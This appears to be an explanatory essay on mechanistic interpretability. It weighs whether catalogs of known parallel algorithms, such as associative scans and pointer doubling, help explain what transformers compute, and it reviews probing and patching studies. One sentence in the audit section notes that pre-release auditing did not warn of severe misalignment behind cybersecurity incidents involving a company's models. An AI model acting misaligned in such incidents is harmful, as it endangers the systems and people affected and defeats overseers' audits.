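# Using catalogs of known parallel algorithms to interpret neural networks

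## Neural networks, algorithms and the idea of a catalog

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose the procedure that trains a network, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained network carries out, so researchers have to recover it from the network's weights (the numerical parameters set by training) and activations (the intermediate values computed for a given input). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

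Sometimes the algorithm that researchers recover from a network is already known. Some small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, represent numbers as points on circles and combine them with standard trigonometry. If this happens often, researchers could start from a catalog of known algorithms or program parts and treat each entry as a candidate account of what the network computes. Researchers in the field disagree about whether this is a good idea.

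### How a transformer computes

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single digits. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. A stack of layers modifies these vectors, and a final matrix then converts each vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

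Every layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information passes between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the others to get scores, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. In language models, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that the layer applies to each position separately, using the same weights.

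Neither part replaces the vector that it receives; each adds its output to it. If x stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then what leaves the layer is

x + Attn(x) + MLP(x + Attn(x)),

apart from a rescaling step that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, also leave out of their version of the formula. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128 of them, so that several layers can pass information along the same stream without getting in each other's way.

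This layout restricts which procedures a network can carry out. Within a layer the network processes all positions at once, but a position in layer 5 can use only what other positions held after layer 4. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before. GPT-3 has 96 layers whether its input holds ten tokens or a thousand. The limit also affects tiny models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and found that "induction heads" developed only in the models with two attention layers. An induction head continues a repeated passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. This requires a head in an earlier layer to have marked each position with the token that precedes it. A language model can get past the limit on a single pass by generating text,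 since each token it produces becomes input to the next pass.

### Function, algorithm and weights

Saying that a network receives eight numbers and returns their sum describes its function, meaning which output belongs to which input, but not how it computes the sum. One method adds the numbers one by one. For 5, 2, 7, 1, 3, 8, 6 and 4, the running totals are 7, 14, 15, 18, 26, 32 and 36. Each total depends on the one before it, so the method takes seven steps in a row. Another method adds neighbors in pairs. The first round gives 7, 8, 11 and 10, the second gives 15 and 21, and the third gives 36. This method also uses seven additions, but those within a round do not depend on one another, so a parallel machine finishes in three rounds. For 1,024 numbers, the first method takes 1,023 steps and the second takes ten rounds.

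These two algorithms compute the same function but produce different intermediate values. The value 26, the total of the first six numbers, occurs only in the first method, and 21, the total of the last four, occurs only in the second. Nobody can tell from correct answers alone which method produced them, but the number of layers gives a hint. If a layer performs one round of additions, a four-layer transformer has enough layers for the pairwise method but not for the sequential one. The transformer could also use an approach that neither pencil-and-paper method suggests. A head that weights all eight positions equally outputs their average, and eight times the average is the sum, so one layer may be enough. A list of candidate algorithms drawn up without considering the architecture could easily omit this one.

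The same algorithm can be implemented by many different sets of weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, changes the individual numbers but not the computation, so the model behaves exactly as before. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three corresponding levels of analysis, which he called computational, algorithmic and implementational. A catalog of algorithms belongs to the algorithmic level, but a researcher who inspects a network finds only weights and activations, which belong to the implementational level.

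### Circuits, probes and patching

Researchers use a few standard tools to draw conclusions about algorithms from a network's weights and activations. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behavior. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph whose nodes are parts such as heads and MLPs, or features (directions or other structures in the activations that stand for a concept), and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Researchers often consider a circuit found when the subgraph alone recovers the network's performance on a chosen set of inputs. This shows which parts suffice for those inputs, but not which procedure they carry out. In the adding network, for example, a circuit of three heads in three successive layers would be consistent with the pairwise method, but also with other three-stage methods.

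A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from the activations. If a probe can read off the value 21, information that determines 21 is present in those activations, but this does not show that the network uses it. For example, if a simple linear probe has access to all eight positions and these still hold the original numbers, it will output 21 with perfect accuracy because the probe itself adds them.

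Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information that its activations seem to hold. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes. For example, one place in the network may seem to hold the total of the last four numbers. In a second input, 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 8, 6 and 1, the last four numbers total 24 and all eight total 28. If the researcher copies the activations at that place into the run on the first input, the output should become 15 + 24 = 39, which is not the right answer to either input. An output of 28 would suggest that the place already holds the finished sum. If the output stays at 36, that would suggest that the place does not matter for this input. Patching gives causal evidence, but only about the places and pairs of inputs that were tested.

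One use of these tools is an interpretability audit, an inspection meant to establish how a network produces a behavior so that its failures can be predicted. Behavioral tests cover a finite set of inputs, but an account of the algorithm can also predict behavior on other inputs. For example, if the adding network adds numbers in pairs, with one round in each of its three layers, it should fail on sixteen numbers, which need a fourth round. Large models create a practical need for such audits. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its auditing before release had not warned of misalignment that severe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing demand at the same company for forensic work on such cases, which often depends on finding out what drove a model's decision. Nobody there proposes to settle these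 cases with a list of textbook algorithms, and the accounts closest to the adding example concern far smaller networks.

### The proposal to work from a library

In the position paper *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) propose AlgEval, a program in which researchers would focus mainly on Marr's middle level and study it with a shared library. They argue that the field has collected many findings about isolated mechanisms, often by exploring without a clear hypothesis, but has little theory to connect them.

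The library's unit is the algorithmic primitive, a basic operation that serves as a building block for larger algorithms. Researchers have already described several in language models, such as detecting that a token has occurred before, or retrieving a stored item by a key. They have also found combinations. One well-known circuit picks the right name to end a sentence like "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave the keys to". It does so with some heads that detect the repeated name, some that steer attention away from it, and some that copy the remaining one. Eberle and colleagues liken the primitives to a vocabulary and the rules for combining them to a grammar. They set out five steps:

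1. Build a library of primitives, each tied to tasks and mechanisms. An entry may come from decades of algorithm theory or from observation of a network.
2. Collect simple tasks that require particular primitives, for example copying a sequence in which no token repeats.
3. Build a library of the mechanisms that implement each primitive inside a network, together with the tools that identify them.
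4. Study composition, that is, how primitives combine across layers and during text generation, and whether the same combinations recur in other tasks and models.
5. Remove or alter the supposed primitive in the network, and use causal interventions and statistical tests to establish what role it plays.

Researchers add each new primitive they find to the library, along with its tasks, mechanisms and methods, so the collection grows with use. A primitive can be part of several algorithms, and different networks may implement it by different mechanisms, so a researcher who has found the mechanism still has to identify the algorithm.

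Much of this remains a plan. The paper lists candidate primitives but leaves open how they are related, for instance whether the optimization methods that some transformers appear to run are primitives or compounds of simpler ones. It describes RASP, an existing programming language modeled on the transformer's operations, as so far inapplicable to real-world models. The paper's own experiment, on route-finding in two Llama models, found no close match with either of the textbook search methods used for comparison.

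They also make a more general argument for starting with hypotheses. Following the neuroscientist Gershman (2021), they hold that nobody can interpret data with an "innocent eye". Gershman's *Just looking* goes through famous discoveries that seem to have needed no theory. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, for example, discovered by accident that some cells in the cat's visual cortex respond to edges, when the edge of a glass slide cast a moving shadow on the animal's retina. Gershman asks whether they could have made that discovery without the concept of an edge. The concept also fitted imperfectly, since many of these cells stop responding when the edge grows too long. Decades later, two modelers gave a good explanation by proposing that the cells signal prediction errors. Gershman extends the argument to "hypothesis-free" statistical methods, since researchers can tell a meaningful pattern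 from garbage only by comparing it with ideas they already have.

This is a good argument for having hypotheses, but a weaker one for having a fixed list of them. Gershman also retells the story of the drunkard who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see, and suggests that neuroscientists may find so many spatial maps in the brain because maps are what they know how to find. He writes that "the only way to observe new things is to think new thoughts". A catalog of textbook algorithms consists of old thoughts, so it likewise directs researchers toward what they already know how to find.

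### The case for looking first

Olah (2023) argues for the opposite policy in *Interpretability Dreams*, describing mechanistic interpretability as a bottom-up approach that studies small pieces of a network "without an a priori theory". Olah concedes that this is a strange decision, since people usually have larger questions in mind. In Olah's experience, however, a network contains a great deal of computation that correlates with any plausible hypothesis, so a top-down search tends to find support even for a mistaken one.

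For example, one might guess that an image classifier contains a detector for dog heads, and such networks reliably do. The layers just before that detector contain others for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A linear probe on one of those earlier layers will therefore find a "dog head detector" that the layer does not yet have. The probe can't show that the guess, though right about the network, is wrong about that layer. The probe that does its own adding fails in the same way.

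Olah instead proposes studying circuits small enough that claims about them can be checked by mathematical reasoning, then building larger claims on those. Olah acknowledges that each claim covers very little of what the model does. If the same features and circuits recur across networks, Olah can also imagine cataloging them in a kind of periodic table, where each entry would help researchers begin to understand the next model. Induction heads entered such a catalog in roughly this way, through work on toy models. Eberle and colleagues also accept entries that come from observation, so the two sides disagree less about whether to keep a catalog than about whether it should include a textbook algorithm before anyone has seen it in a network.

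In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata urges researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits rather than start from a list of hypothesized features and try to extract them. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B sorted neurons by the direction of their activation and classified about 90 percent of the cases as having one main job and only 2 to 4 percent as not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, in an older model and with weaker tools. If the Qwen3-32B figures hold up, direct inspection is far less hopeless than many researchers had assumed. However, they describe only what single neurons respond to, and a complete list of those responses would not be an algorithm.

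In the same essay, Cammarata withdraws an earlier interpretation. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took it for a case of superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into shared neurons for later layers to separate again, and it became a standard example. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination, and that it was ordinary generalization. If so, two of the most committed bottom-up researchers read a theory into a small circuit. Working bottom-up did not free them from preconceptions, but it did produce a claim specific enough for one of them to check and withdraw.

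The dispute is also about time, since complete bottom-up explanations of networks are slow to produce and a reliable shortcut would be useful. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by decomposing them, but has shifted toward work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

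A catalog may speed up and sharpen the work, or it may bias it. If Eberle and colleagues are right, a researcher with a catalog should reach the correct account sooner and be able to predict something as specific as the value 21 at a certain position after the second layer. Olah's position implies that the researcher will also find 21 in networks that never use it, and will see no reason to look further.

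## Choosing which algorithms to put in the catalog

A catalog can only help if it contains the algorithm that the network runs, or something close to it. A long list of implausible entries wastes time and invites accidental matches. The architecture offers a way to shorten the list. A transformer works on all positions at once but has a fixed number of layers, so the likeliest candidates are parallel algorithms, which finish in few rounds by doing many operations in each. The usual stock includes these:

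| Entry | What it does | Parallel rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Combines n items into one result, such as a sum | about log2 n |
| Associative scan | Computes all running totals of n items | about log2 n |
| Pointer doubling | Follows a chain of k links | about log2 k |
| Sorting network | Sorts n items by a fixed schedule of comparisons and swaps | n in a simple version, fewer in better ones |
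| Graph connectivity | Finds which nodes of a graph hang together | of order log D, where D is the largest distance within a connected part |
| Matrix iteration | Improves an approximate solution by repeated matrix multiplication | depends on the accuracy required |

### What the existing lists record

Textbooks on parallel algorithms typically count processors and time steps. *AlgoWiki* (Voevodin, Antonov and Dongarra, 2017) describes an open encyclopedia that gives more detail and uses the same headings for every algorithm. Each entry gives the number of operations on a serial machine, the number of steps with unlimited processors, and a graph showing which operations depend on the results of others. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log2 n steps and n − 1 additions. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, also takes log2 n steps but needs n log2 n complex additions.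 Both might fit into the same number of layers, but the Fourier transform would need much more computation in those layers. *Representation of algorithmic approaches in the AlgoWiki electronic encyclopedia* (Antonov, 2019) adds chains that link a problem to its methods, algorithms and implementations. These chains group rival algorithms by problem, which is how an interpretability researcher would want to look them up.

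These lists don't say how much data each processor has to hold between steps. In a transformer, that data has to fit into the vector at one position. AlgoWiki has sections for numerical stability and arithmetic precision, but these address whether 32-bit numbers can replace 64-bit ones, while language models often run on 16 bits or fewer.

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 algorithms, chosen from 94 algorithms and data structures in the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, known as CLRS after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. For each algorithm, it records the inputs, the outputs and "hints", which are the intermediate states that the textbook's pseudocode passes through. The hints are close to what a researcher needs, because they specify which values should exist after each step. The selection of algorithms is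 less suitable. It leaves out tasks with numerical answers, which include most of number theory, and algorithms that allocate extra memory, such as merge sort. These exclusions are sensible for a benchmark, but they would remove modular arithmetic from the catalog, and researchers have recognized a known algorithm in networks trained on it.

The pseudocode is also mostly sequential. In *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) tested whether this matters for graph neural networks, in which every node updates itself using messages from its neighbors. Bubble sort compares one pair of items at a time, which leaves nearly all nodes idle. Odd-even transposition sort compares and swaps items 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on simultaneously, then items 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, and sorts n items in at most n rounds. Networks that learned parallel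 algorithms for searching, sorting and a graph problem trained much faster than those that learned sequential ones, and often made better predictions on inputs four times as large as any in training. The comparison assumes that a layer performs one elementary operation per node, which Engelmayer and colleagues admit is somewhat problematic. In *SALSA-CLRS*, Minder et al. (2023) extended the benchmark with distributed and randomized graph algorithms, which fit graph neural networks better.

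These networks had the algorithm's steps in their training data, but a network trained this way may still not follow them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort, which moves one item at a time into its place among those already sorted. They then applied the network's output decoder to its intermediate states on 64 sequences of 16 numbers. Half of the sequences came out fully sorted after step 4, while insertion sort itself finished none of them before step 14. The network also predicted the hints (the algorithm's intermediate steps) poorly. It had apparently learned a quicker way to the answer, so even the algorithm a network was trained to imitate is only one of several candidates.

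### From steps to layers

The case for preferring parallel algorithms rests on theorems about what transformers can express. One group of results concerns finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states that read a sequence and change state after each symbol. A parity automaton, for example, has two states and switches between them whenever it reads a 1, so its final state indicates whether the number of 1s is odd. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer with on the order of log T layers can simulate any finite automaton on a sequence of T symbols, whereas reading the symbols one at a time takes T steps.

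Their construction combines the changes of state before working out the states. Each symbol has a small table listing the next state for each current state. Two neighboring tables combine into one table for both symbols, two of those into a table for four, and so on. How the tables are grouped doesn't affect the result, so this is an associative scan, and after about log2 T rounds every position has a table for all the symbols up to that point. Looking up the starting state in that table gives the current state. With |Q| states, the construction needs vectors of length order |Q| and MLPs of order |Q|², which is modest for a small automaton.

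Many automata belong to a class called solvable, for which the number of layers does not need to grow with T. A theorem by Krohn and Rhodes breaks such an automaton into counters that wrap around and memory cells that some symbols overwrite, each feeding into the next. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind of part. To find the parity, for example, a head spreads its attention evenly over the sequence, which gives the share of 1s, and the MLP converts this into a count and then into odd or even. However, the bounds on width grow at least exponentially with the number of states. Automata that can produce every rearrangement of five objects are not solvable. Liu and colleagues showed that constant depth is impossible for these automata at reasonable width and precision, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe to be different are the same.

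A catalog should have at least three entries for parity: following the state symbol by symbol, a scan, and counting. A seven-layer network that reads 100 symbols probably has too few layers for the first, but it could use either of the others.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a more general correspondence. It uses a standard model of data centers called massively parallel computation, in which many machines work on one problem and each has far less memory than the input would fill. In each round, a machine can perform any computation on the data in its memory, then exchanges messages with other machines, sending and receiving no more than its memory can hold. An algorithm's efficiency is measured by the number of rounds it takes.

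If such a method takes R rounds, a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry it out. In the proof, each position simulates a machine. The functions that produce queries, keys and values do the local computation, and attention delivers the messages. Because attention returns an average, several messages to the same machine arrive mixed together. The construction therefore sends each message in several copies, spread over different parts of the vector, so that the receiver can recover it. These copies require long vectors. If each machine has a memory of N^δ words for an input of length N, the vectors need a length of order N^(4δ) log N. Once δ reaches 1/4, one vector is longer than the whole input and the theorem becomes trivial. In the conference version of the paper, Sanford and colleagues report that later work removes this restriction as long as δ is below 1.

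Conversely, the machines can simulate L transformer layers in O(L) rounds. One machine per token computes its query, key and value, one machine per pair of tokens multiplies query and key, and other machines pass the vectors around and add up the results. This takes about N² machines, whereas the transformers in the first theorem simulate algorithms that use at most about N. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) calls the relationship "very coarse" because of this gap.

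The theorems also assume that numbers have a precision of order log N bits, that the dimension of the vectors grows more slowly than the input length, and that MLPs can compute any function of a single position. Real MLPs are small networks, so a proof may use one layer for a calculation that no real layer of that size could perform.

The correspondence nonetheless lets researchers apply limits from parallel computing to transformers. Theorists conjecture that any method in this model needs at least on the order of log N rounds to tell one large cycle from two half-sized ones. If they are right, transformers of limited width need depth of order log D to decide whether a graph is connected. A shallow network that seems to solve the problem on ever larger graphs must then be relying on some property of the test graphs. Such a bound rules nothing out for a particular three-layer network on graphs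 of 50 nodes, because it doesn't specify the constant factor.

### Pointer doubling

Following a chain of links seems highly sequential, because you can't follow the second link until you know where the first one leads. Sanford and colleagues studied a version they call k-hop induction heads, in which the network repeats an ordinary induction head's lookup k times, starting each new lookup where the last one ended.

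In the string b a e b c a b e b d e, the last letter, e, is at position 11. The previous e is at position 8, so the first hop leads to position 9, which holds a b. The b before that is at position 7, so the second hop leads to position 8. The third leads to position 4 and the fourth to position 2, so the answer for four hops is the letter a.

With pointer doubling, every position first finds its own one-hop destination. Each position then looks up the pointer stored at its destination, which gives all of them a two-hop pointer. Doing this again gives four hops:

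| Position | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 4 | none |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | none |
| 4 | 2 | none | none |

Position 11 reaches position 2 after two rounds of doubling, and sixteen hops would take only four rounds. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers can solve the task (the brackets mean rounding down). The two extra layers make the first hop, as in an ordinary induction head.

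They then trained small transformers with two to six layers on random strings of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Each network had to handle anything from 0 to 16 hops. The six-layer network did well up to 16 hops, the five-layer network up to 8, the four-layer network up to 4 and the three-layer network up to 2, while the two-layer network managed only the ordinary one-hop task. The formula predicts this threshold. Doubling the networks' width and number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer.

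The attention patterns were also close to the construction. On one 16-hop input, heads in layers 2 to 6 of the six-layer network attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back. A head can only attend to a place that earlier layers have located, so perfect doubling would give 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The 3 in layer 5 cannot by itself explain the 8 in layer 6, because a pointer stored three hops back leads at most four hops further, to 7. Other heads presumably supply the rest. Measurements of all heads over ten inputs showed the same increase with depth. On 16-hop inputs, the four-layer network got 61 percent of tokens wrong, and only its one-hop pattern was clear.

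This is good evidence that the larger networks learned something like doubling, but it is correlational. Sanford and colleagues compared attention patterns with the predicted destinations and did not patch activations to see whether the answers changed accordingly. They call the result on the single input "not conclusive".

### From expressible to learned

A proof that some setting of the weights implements an algorithm does not show that training will find it. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols, and for every automaton the best of 20 runs reached more than 99 percent accuracy. They do not claim that the networks found the constructions in their proofs, and they examined only a few simple models. In one, which tracked a position on a line with walls at both ends, some attention heads detected the nearest wall, as their construction for that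 task requires.

The parity networks were less accurate on longer sequences and when the proportion of 1s differed from that in training, especially when they had rarely seen that number of 1s. A scan never counts the 1s, so these errors favor the counting method, with an MLP that has learned "odd" or "even" separately for each familiar number. The networks could have expressed either method, so their errors were a better clue than the theorem to which one they had learned.

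The algorithm a network learns can depend on the amount of training data. When Sanford and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples, the six-layer network handled three hops far better than the four-layer one. It appeared to take one hop in each of layers 4, 5 and 6, and showed no sign of doubling. With unlimited examples, the same architecture learned doubling.

It also matters whether the links are stored in the network's weights or given in its input. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) stored them in the weights by training small GPT-2 models on invented facts about people, such as who teaches whom. They then asked questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" with up to four relations. Patching showed that the model took one hop after another, because its answers depended on the first person in the chain at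 layer 1, on the second mainly at layers 2 and 3, and on later people at deeper layers. Doubling would require the model to merge "teacher of" and "instructor of" into a single relation before it knew whom the question was about, so it would have to hold a table covering everybody at one position. In the k-hop task, that table is spread over the whole string, with one pointer at each position.

Yao and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why depth must grow with k. If the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question, some sets of relations require

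L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where L is the number of layers, p the number of bits per value, d the width and H the number of heads. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers, this demands a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops. The theorem also requires k to be smaller than the number of people, which was at most 500. The evidence for one hop at a time is therefore the patching experiment. For large language models the picture is less clear. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work that found no evidence that such models use their later layers to combine partial results in multi-hop questions.

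Theory has started to address learning too. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph until it gets stuck and then backs up. The paper proves that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead by a form of doubling, so six layers can look 9 steps ahead and ten layers 129. It also proves that a transformer can learn depth-first search from suitably chosen training data, but only for a two-layer network, which does no doubling. The paper leaves open whether a transformer can learn the doubling method.

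### Entries that are not textbook algorithms

The proofs and textbooks describe exact, general and efficient algorithms. But training selects for low error on the training data, which a network can often achieve with a cruder method. If the catalog contains only algorithms of the first kind, researchers will choose the closest match even if the network uses a cruder method.

A solution that theorists can dismiss for long sequences may be practical at the lengths someone actually trains on, and lookup tables are the clearest example. Liu and colleagues note that a very wide network of constant depth could memorize the answer to every possible sequence, and they exclude such solutions by limiting the width. For 100 binary symbols, the full table would have 2^100 rows, which no network can store. Liu and colleagues also exclude a compromise in which each of √T layers handles √T symbols at once,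 where T is the sequence length, because its width grows exponentially with √T. At T = 100, however, this means ten layers that handle ten symbols each, and ten binary symbols have only 1,024 combinations, few enough for a small network to handle.

Multi-hop questions have a similar competing algorithm. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction that stores the whole tree of possible answers in the embedding of the first person, so later layers only have to select a branch. With 20 relations and four hops, the tree has 160,000 endpoints, so this algorithm is a serious candidate only for short chains.

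The catalog should include approximate versions of algorithms because the proofs often rely on exactness that a trained network may not have. In the k-hop construction, a head has to read from exactly one position, but softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, gives every visible position some weight. The proof scales up the scores until the weights on the other positions round to zero. A trained head may leave some weight on those positions, and may then become less accurate as the string gets longer and more positions share the weight. The exact and approximate versions have the same steps, so a researcher would know to look for this loss of accuracy only if the catalog entry specified the error.

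Heuristics are harder to list because each depends on the quirks of a task. The four-layer network that failed at 16 hops still got 39 percent of tokens right, while guessing among the four letters would get 25 percent. Sanford and colleagues suspect that it drew inferences from the small alphabet without following the chain at all. A researcher whose catalog contained only pointer-following algorithms, and who knew only that the network beat chance, might have concluded that it was doing pointer doubling badly.

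## Predicting what each candidate would look like inside

To test whether a network runs an algorithm from the catalog, a researcher has to work out which values the algorithm would leave at which positions after each layer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did this for one task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* They described four algorithms that a transformer might use and derived a signature for each, meaning the pattern of measurements to expect if a network runs that algorithm. They then checked which signatures their trained models showed.

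### Keeping track of shuffled objects

In this task, a network reads a series of actions that rearrange three or five objects and must output the current order after each action. With three objects, the actions might be "swap positions 2 and 3", "rotate the last item to the front" and "swap positions 1 and 2". These change ABC to ACB, then to BAC, then back to ABC. In the main experiments, each action is a single token. There are six possible actions for three objects and 120 for five.

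Mathematicians call these actions permutations, and the current order corresponds to the product of all permutations so far. Many problems reduce to this task, although it looks artificial. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that permutations of five objects are enough to express any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. These include simulating a finite automaton and evaluating a Boolean expression. Because the theorem is about how hard the problems are, a network that follows a chess game need not translate the moves into permutations. Li and colleagues leave open whether the mechanisms they found also serve other tasks.

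The product's parity doesn't depend on the order of the actions. Any permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether this takes an even or odd number of swaps. The parity is the same however the permutation is made. Rotating three objects takes two swaps, so a rotation is even. The product is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd actions, so a network can find its parity by counting the odd actions. In the example, two of the three actions are odd, so the result must be even. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, leaving three of six for three objects or 60 of 120 for five.

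### Four update rules

Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the actions, let sₜ = a₁a₂…aₜ be the state after t actions, and let h(t, l) be what the network holds at position t after layer l. At layer 0, every position holds its own action.

The sequential algorithm adds one action per layer. Position t keeps aₜ until its neighbor has a finished state, and then computes

h(t, t−1) = h(t−1, t−2) · aₜ = sₜ.

Tracking states one per layer takes seven layers for eight actions and 99 layers for 100. A 12-layer model could compute only the first 13 states this way. If it answers correctly for all 100, we can rule out this method without looking inside the model.

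The constant-depth parallel algorithm goes from h(t, 0) = aₜ to h(t, l) = sₜ at every position within a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. It exists for three objects because each action is equivalent to zero, one or two rotations, with or without a fixed swap afterwards, such as swapping positions 2 and 3. Each swap reverses the direction in which later rotations count. The network can therefore compute the parity of the number of swaps at every position, use the parities to give each rotation a plus or minus sign, and add up the signed rotations modulo 3. The three actions in the example contribute 0, −1 and −2, which add up to 0 modulo 3, and the number of swaps is even, so the objects are back at ABC. Splitting actions into rotations and swaps is a small case of the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language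 Models* (2026) proves that a transformer can stack one block of layers for each part of the decomposition. For five objects, theorists expect that no constant-depth method exists.

The associative scan combines neighboring segments. Its rule is

h(t, l) = h(t−2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1),

and a position near the start simply keeps its result once its segment reaches back to a₁. For eight actions, the last position develops like this:

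- After layer 1 it holds a₇a₈, because it has combined its own action with that of position 7.
- After layer 2 it holds a₅a₆a₇a₈, with a₅a₆ from position 6.
- After layer 3 it holds all eight, with a₁a₂a₃a₄ from position 4.

These are products of two, four and eight actions. Six rounds cover 64 actions and seven cover 128, so 100 actions need seven rounds, which fit easily into 12 layers. Until the last round, the final position holds a change of order rather than an order.

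The parity-associative algorithm splits each position's contents into two parts. One is the parity of sₜ, which the network computes in the first few layers by counting and then carries along unchanged. The other is the "parity complement", meaning whatever else it takes to identify the state. The network builds up the complement with a scan:

κ(t, l) = comp(κ(t−2^(l−1), l−1), κ(t, l−1)).

Li and colleagues deliberately leave the function comp vague, because different training runs seemed to represent the complement differently.

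### What probes and patching should show

At every layer, Li and colleagues trained one linear probe to read the state sₜ from position t and another to read its parity. If a model tracks 100 actions sequentially, each layer should add one readable state. If it uses a scan, the number of readable states should double with each layer, from 2 to 4 and on to 64, until all 100 are readable after layer 7.

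Their version of activation patching uses two sequences that differ only in the first action and therefore end in different states. They run the model on the altered sequence, but at one layer they replace the activations at positions 1 to t with those from the original sequence. The effect is

(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered),

where D is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. A value of 1 means that the patch has fully restored the original answer, and 0 means that it has done nothing.

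The result depends on where the information about a₁ is at that layer. In a scan over eight actions, it reaches the last position through position 2 after layer 1 and through position 4 after layer 2, and it arrives after layer 3. A patch works only if it extends that far. In the sequential algorithm, the information moves one position per layer. For eight actions, the predictions after layers 1, 2 and 3 are as follows:

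| Algorithm | States a probe can read | Parities a probe can read | Positions to restore, counted from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | first 2, 3, 4 | the same, if stored linearly | 2, 3, 4 |
| Constant-depth parallel | all 8 from a fixed layer on | all 8 by the same layer | all 8 after that layer |
| Associative scan | first 2, 4, 8 | the same, if stored linearly | 2, 4, 8 |
| Parity-associative | first 2, 4, 8 | all 8 from an early layer on | 2, 4, 8 if both answers have the same parity, otherwise all 8 |

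The predictions for the sequential algorithm and the scan are identical after one layer. They differ only in deeper layers, and the difference becomes very large on long sequences.

If a model uses the parity-associative algorithm, patching should have an unusual effect. When altering the first action changes the parity of the final order, the last position already has the wrong parity by layer 2. Restoring positions 1 to 4 then repairs the complement but not the parity, so the model should output an order of the wrong parity. When the two answers have the same parity, the same patch should restore the original answer completely. Averaged over both kinds of pairs, the measurements should show a band where patching restores the answer about halfway.

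### Two groups of models

Li and colleagues generated one million different sequences of 100 actions for the experiments with three and five objects, trained on 90 percent of them and kept the rest for analysis. Most of the detailed measurements come from Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text. They also trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of other sizes, some pretrained and some starting from random weights, with up to 12 orderings of the training data.

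Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the constant-depth algorithm in any of the models. The models formed two groups, one with the signature of the associative scan and one with that of the parity-associative algorithm. Even models that differed only in the order of their training data could fall into different groups. Probing and patching always assigned a model to the same group, which is some evidence that the grouping is right, because the two methods fail in different ways. When patched, the parity-associative models also made the predicted mistake of giving orders with the wrong parity. In the final version of the paper, Li and colleagues add that the patching results varied little across 200 pairs of inputs.

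Three other measurements separated the groups:

- **Attention.** Models in the parity-associative group had "parity heads" in their early layers, which attend mainly to odd actions. In a three-object model, the two clearest ones favored odd actions at 90 and 86 percent of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the corresponding scan model exceeded 3.3 percent.
- **Length.** All models became unreliable on sequences much longer than those in training. In scan models, accuracy on the state and on its parity fell below 98 percent at the same length. In parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct for longer than the state. The scan models generally coped better with long sequences.
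- **Training.** Scan models learned parity and state together. Parity-associative models first learned the parity for all 100 positions and only then the state.

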